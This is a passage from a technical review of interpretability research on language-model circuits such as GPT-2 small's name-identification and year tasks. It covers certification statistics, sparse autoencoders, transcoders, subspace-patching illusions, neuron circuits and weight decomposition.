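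The number of prompts needed depends on how far the true success rate is above the cutoff. Write μ for the true rate, τ for the cutoff and α for the accepted risk of error. For a single set of heads, the minimum is:

average number of prompt pairs ≥ log(1/α) / D

D = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With a cutoff of 90% and a risk of 5%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 180 prompt pairs on average, while one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. The number of pairs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the cutoff, so a gap five times smaller requires almost thirty times as many pairs.

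Showing that some set of three heads is sufficient by averaging the evidence takes little data, because it requires finding only one set that works, whereas showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every candidate. In tests on seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, ruling out every individual head took about 1,000 prompt pairs, and ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers certified 220 of the 223 sufficiency claims they tested in these models, and predicted fairly well how many prompt pairs they would need.

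The certificates for the name task cover only a fixed set of templates and names, so they provide no guarantee about new wordings. They also don't explain how the heads work. Still, a certificate would support a published claim that three heads are sufficient better than an average over 100 prompts would.

### Smaller and larger models

*What Survives Distillation?* compares GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 gets 35.2% of name-task prompts right, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2 small in the same test. This is worse than guessing between the two names, because DistilGPT-2 tends to rank the repeated one higher. On the year task, its accuracy is 87.3%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2 small.

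The paper attributes the difference to depth. The steering heads and name movers are in layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2 small, and none of the smaller model's heads took over the name movers' role. On the year task, head 4.1 in the smaller model attends to the prompt in almost the same way as head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, with an average correlation of 0.945. The paper describes this as the mechanism moving to an earlier layer in the smaller model.

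A simpler possibility is that head 4.1 started as a copy of head 9.1 and training preserved it. The smaller model began training with copies of every other layer of the original, so this would be the case if its layer 4 came from the original's layer 9, the layer the paper pairs it with. The paper also uses a list of year-task heads that differs from the circuit of Hanna and colleagues, and it doesn't trace the connections between heads in the smaller model. The result shows that the ability and one head's attention pattern survived, but it doesn't establish that the whole circuit did.

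In larger models, the algorithm seems more stable than the heads that carry it out. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the name task through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges's team found that the algorithm stayed much the same while individual components changed. This fits the Pythia-160M results, where the number of heads carrying the answer kept changing while accuracy stayed steady.

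Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what models share without trying to match their attention heads. A core is a small set of directions in the residual stream that a task depends on. Schiffman tests a core by keeping only those directions, removing them, or reversing the activations along them. The six models range from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

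For the name task, a core at the last token alone could reverse the answer, but removing it left most of the model's performance intact. Schiffman then added a second core at the repeated name. Together, the two cores take up between 16 and 143 dimensions, depending on the model. The score here is 1 for perfect performance, 0.5 for chance and 0 when every answer is reversed:

| Change to the cores | Score across the six models |
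|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores | above 0.99 |
| Reverse either core alone | below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53–0.69 |

Most of the published circuit's heads write at these two positions, but the task itself accounts for part of this agreement. Schiffman's paired prompts differ only in which name is repeated. In any model that succeeds, that information enters at the repeated name and has to reach the last token.

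The connection between the cores is more informative. A linear map fitted in each model predicted on average 77% of the last-token core's response to a change at the repeated name. Maps from other models, adjusted for their different coordinates, predicted 60%, while maps with the coordinates matched at random predicted none. The models therefore seem to pass on the information in a similar form, though this doesn't show that they compute it with similar heads.

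### Is one small model worth studying?

Schiffman argues that researchers who study a single trained network risk describing accidents of its training run, and that they should look for what independently trained models have in common. The ten Pythia runs support this concern. Depending on the run studied, a paper could have reported that one head carries the answer or that five do.

Researchers usually defend studying GPT-2 small by calling it a model organism, as in the 2026 comparison with the laboratory mouse. *What Survives Distillation?* adds that the name and year circuits are among the most causally validated in any language model, because several independent studies and methods support them. That is a good reason to test new methods on these circuits, but repeated studies of one model can't show that the result applies to another. Both circuits also fail some of the stricter tests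 in GPT-2 small itself.

Another objection is that researchers openly prefer behaviours with one-word answers and a simple procedure that a person can guess in advance. This makes the work feasible, but it means we can't infer from successful case studies how much of a model's behaviour has a compact explanation. GPT-2 small's limited abilities narrow the choice of tasks further. When Rai and colleagues tried addition on it, it got every problem wrong, so there was no circuit to look for.

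Results on other tasks suggest that the name task can be done with unusually few heads. Across the ten Pythia runs, He and colleagues found sufficient sets of two to four heads for verb agreement and for choosing "he" or "she". Continuing a repeated sequence of random words seems at least as simple, but they found no sufficient set with fewer than twelve heads.

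## Smaller units than heads and layers

In the name task, head 10.2 is a backup name mover. Kissane and colleagues found that it also copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. When they ablated each head in layer 10, head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. Copying digits may be the same function as copying names, but completing web addresses is hard to describe that way.

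The example shows a general problem with circuits made of whole heads and layers. A label that fits a head on one set of prompts may not fit it on others, and ablating the head removes all its functions at once. Researchers have therefore tried smaller units: features, directions, neurons and pieces of the weight matrices.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation a, it computes:

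f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b) + c)

reconstruction = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is the feature's strength. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants b and c to minimise:

|a − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has two terms. The first keeps the reconstruction close to the original activations, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

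Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the concatenated outputs of the layer's twelve heads, 64 numbers each, as input. Each feature direction therefore has twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. The researchers read the ten features most closely tied to each head and found that all ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads. They therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement and because an autoencoder can split one function into features that look unrelated. They confirmed several functions without using features for only one head, 10.2.

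Examining features also revealed a difference between two induction heads. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 gives the token to be copied about 0.7 of its attention even when only the current token matches. Head 5.1 gives it less than 0.3 after a one-token match but more than 0.7 after a longer match. This probably helps explain why the name circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1, because the words before the two occurrences of "John" differ, so only one token matches.

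### What features added to the known circuits

The clearest correction to an older study concerns the position signal, which Wang and colleagues had guessed encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues zeroed the features of attention layer 5 one at a time and found three whose removal clearly lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to a repeated word that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and".

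They then tested this idea, which the autoencoder's features had suggested, with ordinary patching that didn't use the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names, and filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When the replacements came from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", just 43% remained.

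*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* traces the name task through features in the whole model. With attention weights held fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple multiplication, so the researchers can measure a circuit without ablation, which can trigger the backup heads. The feature circuits closely match the published circuit of heads, but they differ between the two name orders.

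On the year task, the transcoder features for MLP 10 likewise agree with the published circuit. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs an activation, so transcoders make the connection between features in two layers easy to calculate:

contribution of i to j = activation of i × (output direction of i · input direction of j)

The second factor is the same for every prompt, so it describes a general connection in the model, while patching measures an effect only on the prompts tested. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which kind each was, and found 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

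O'Neill and Bui used features only to locate heads, not to explain what the heads do. They trained a small autoencoder on ten prompts, half of them contrast prompts, and recorded the strongest feature in each head's output. Heads whose strongest features appeared only on the real prompts were likely to belong to the published circuits. On the name and year tasks, the method matched the published heads better than ACDC did and took less than 15 seconds.

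### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact. To measure the effect of this error, Kissane and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output with its reconstruction and compared the damage with the damage from setting the output to zero (zero ablation). The reconstruction avoided 99% of the damage in layer 0 but only 76% in layer 8, which contains two of the steering heads. Layer 8 also had the smallest share of interpretable features, 60% of a sample of 30. Zero ablation does more damage than most alternatives, so a comparison with mean ablation would probably give lower percentages.

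A feature can also have a convincing description without giving much control over the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on the name task, where they already knew which information mattered: the right name, the repeated name and the order of the names. They first built a feature for each possible value directly from labelled prompts:

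feature for a value = average activation on prompts with that value − average activation on all prompts

To change "Mary" to another name inside the model, they subtracted one of these features and added another. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when the real activation was patched in.

Autoencoder features did worse. With autoencoders trained on name-task prompts, changing two to six features could reverse the order of the names but had only a small effect on the right name. With autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, a measurable effect often required changing 32 or more features. These autoencoders gave no more control than ones with fixed random directions, even though the descriptions of their features agreed with the published role of every head in the circuit. The researchers did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively, so better training might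 narrow the gap.

They also found two faults in the autoencoders. At the query of head 10.0, both names affect the answer, but the autoencoders mostly learned features for the correct name, which has a slightly larger effect on the activation. When the researchers shrank that effect, features for the repeated name appeared. The autoencoders also often split the order of the names, which has only two values, into many features with no clear meaning. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, and many features may represent a single fact.

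### An attempt to read failures from features

In their May 2026 audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used features to look for the cause of failures on the name task. They compared 61 failures with 239 successes, using 24,576 features of the residual stream entering layer 8. The feature that differed most had an average strength of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. An automatic label described it as responding to cryptographic keys.

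The feature was active on 42 of the failures and 3 of the successes, the same numbers as for prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". It was evidently detecting the word. Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first suspected that the cryptographic meaning interfered with the choice of name, but three checks gave no support to this explanation:

- Removing the feature from the stream did not help. Accuracy on the 45 prompts about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one prompt.
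- A classifier that read the raw stream predicted failures as well as one that read the top 100 features. Both scored about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- In five random draws of the prompts, this feature came first only once, although the model failed on most prompts about keys every time.

The feature alone scored 0.839 as a predictor of failure. Based on the counts above, a rule that only checks for the word "keys" would score 0.838, so the feature's strength adds almost nothing to the prediction. The ablation removed only one feature at one layer, and other features may represent the same word, so this test could have missed a cause of the failures. Zhang and colleagues got further by using patching to trace some of the model's errors from the object to the steering heads.

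### A direction that only seems to carry the signal

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation. Let a be the activation from another prompt, b the activation in the current run, and v a direction of length one. The patched activation is:

b + (v · a − v · b) v

This replaces the part of b that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. If the answer changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the information along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this can be wrong, because v can combine two directions with different properties:

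- A disconnected direction d differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output.
- A dormant direction m can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

If v = (d + m)/√2, the difference along m is zero, and the patch changes the activation by:

½ (d · a − d · b) (d + m)

The change along d doesn't affect the model's output, but the change along m does. The patch uses a difference along d to activate m, a direction the model wasn't using.

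The paper gives a toy network that copies its input x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The table shows the results of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What the patch changes | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first value | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second value | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
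| Both of these values in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The third value | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching the halfway direction has the same effect as patching the third value, although only the third value carries the input to the output in a normal run.

The researchers found a similar case in MLP 8, which lies between the steering heads and the name movers but has little role in the published circuit. They used gradient descent to find a direction that would reverse the position signal at the final "to", then tested it on new names and templates. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the layer's neuron activations are disconnected from the layer's output, because the output has only 768 dimensions. They also looked for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

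| Patch | Drop in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in MLP 8 loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. An effective direction can be found even after the layer's weights are replaced with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks, and the steering heads write along it. This supports the original account of the position signal and shows that patching a direction can work when there is other evidence for where to look.

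### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's activations naturally vary along disconnected directions too, so even a correct direction may have a disconnected part. Several of them had developed the method for finding directions by gradient descent.

Their example is the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct answer. However, the original experiments rescaled the shortened direction to length one, and this calculation doesn't. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it would make the output 5, so the third value would pass. The halfway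 direction would also pass, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The example shows that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, but not that it fails in GPT-2 small.

They also consider the evidence from MLP 8 weak because the patch reversed only 4.2% of answers. The original researchers anticipate this objection and argue that several components usually share a signal, so a single one can matter without reversing the answer.

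The deeper disagreement is over what counts as part of a mechanism. MLP 8 could contain two directions that both carry the position signal but normally cancel out, in which case the patch would reveal something real by changing only one of them. The original researchers think this unlikely, because they argue that such a direction should exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate. For tracing a circuit, the whole-layer patch is more informative, because it shows that the model does not depend on MLP 8 for the position signal, whatever the layer contains.

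Wu and colleagues also looked for the position signal in the individual heads of layer 8. No single head was enough to reverse any answers. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together reversed fewer than 20%, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. These are the two heads whose omission mattered most, which agrees with the published circuit, but other heads in the layer also seem to contribute.

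### Returning to single neurons

Using neurons as the units of a circuit requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because many respond to unrelated things, so they expected a circuit of neurons to be too large to understand.

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "like" and "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting each neuron separately at each token position, achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

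Arora and colleagues made this possible with two changes. They used the hidden values inside an MLP layer instead of the individual numbers in its output, which earlier comparisons had used, and this gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The activation function acts on each hidden value separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. No such function acts on the output numbers. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear for a given prompt and needs only one backward pass.

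Analysing GPT-2 small by neuron means considering 36,864 MLP units instead of 12 MLP layers. It also leaves the attention heads undivided, and most of the known computation for the name task happens in those heads. The results from Llama don't change either of the older circuits, but they make the early decision to examine MLP 10 neuron by neuron look more reasonable than it did when most researchers preferred learned features.

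### Splitting the weights

Features, directions and neurons all describe activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead, by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one prompt. A second network estimates each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, at each token. The procedure then multiplies the piece by a number between g and 1 and checks that the model's predictions stay the same. The lower a piece's importance, the more it can be weakened, from not at all at 1 to any amount at 0.

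The predictions have to hold under every combination of these changes. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both may do no harm, even though removing either one alone would. A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss such pairs.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) first recovered the expected two-step induction circuit in a toy model. They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The two sentences required 96 pieces. In MLP 0, two pieces were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing these pieces from the original weights made the correct sport much less likely but had little effect on other facts.

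Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts, but the pieces might only help the model recognise the names. They point out that the edited model still answers "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete. That prompt doesn't contain "Woods", so it doesn't test whether the model can still recognise the name. Two sentences are also too few to show what else the pieces do.

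Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that earlier trials of this approach, including work on GPT-2 small, had tested only random combinations of changes. Their method also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied it to a whole four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model and found interpretable pieces that they could connect into circuits and use to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

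Some of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads. If GPT-2 small works the same way, a list of heads could combine separate functions in one entry and split a single function across several. Braun and colleagues did not study the name or year task, so their result doesn't change the published circuits. The position signal would be a good test, because several heads seem to share it and researchers already know its direction in the residual stream.
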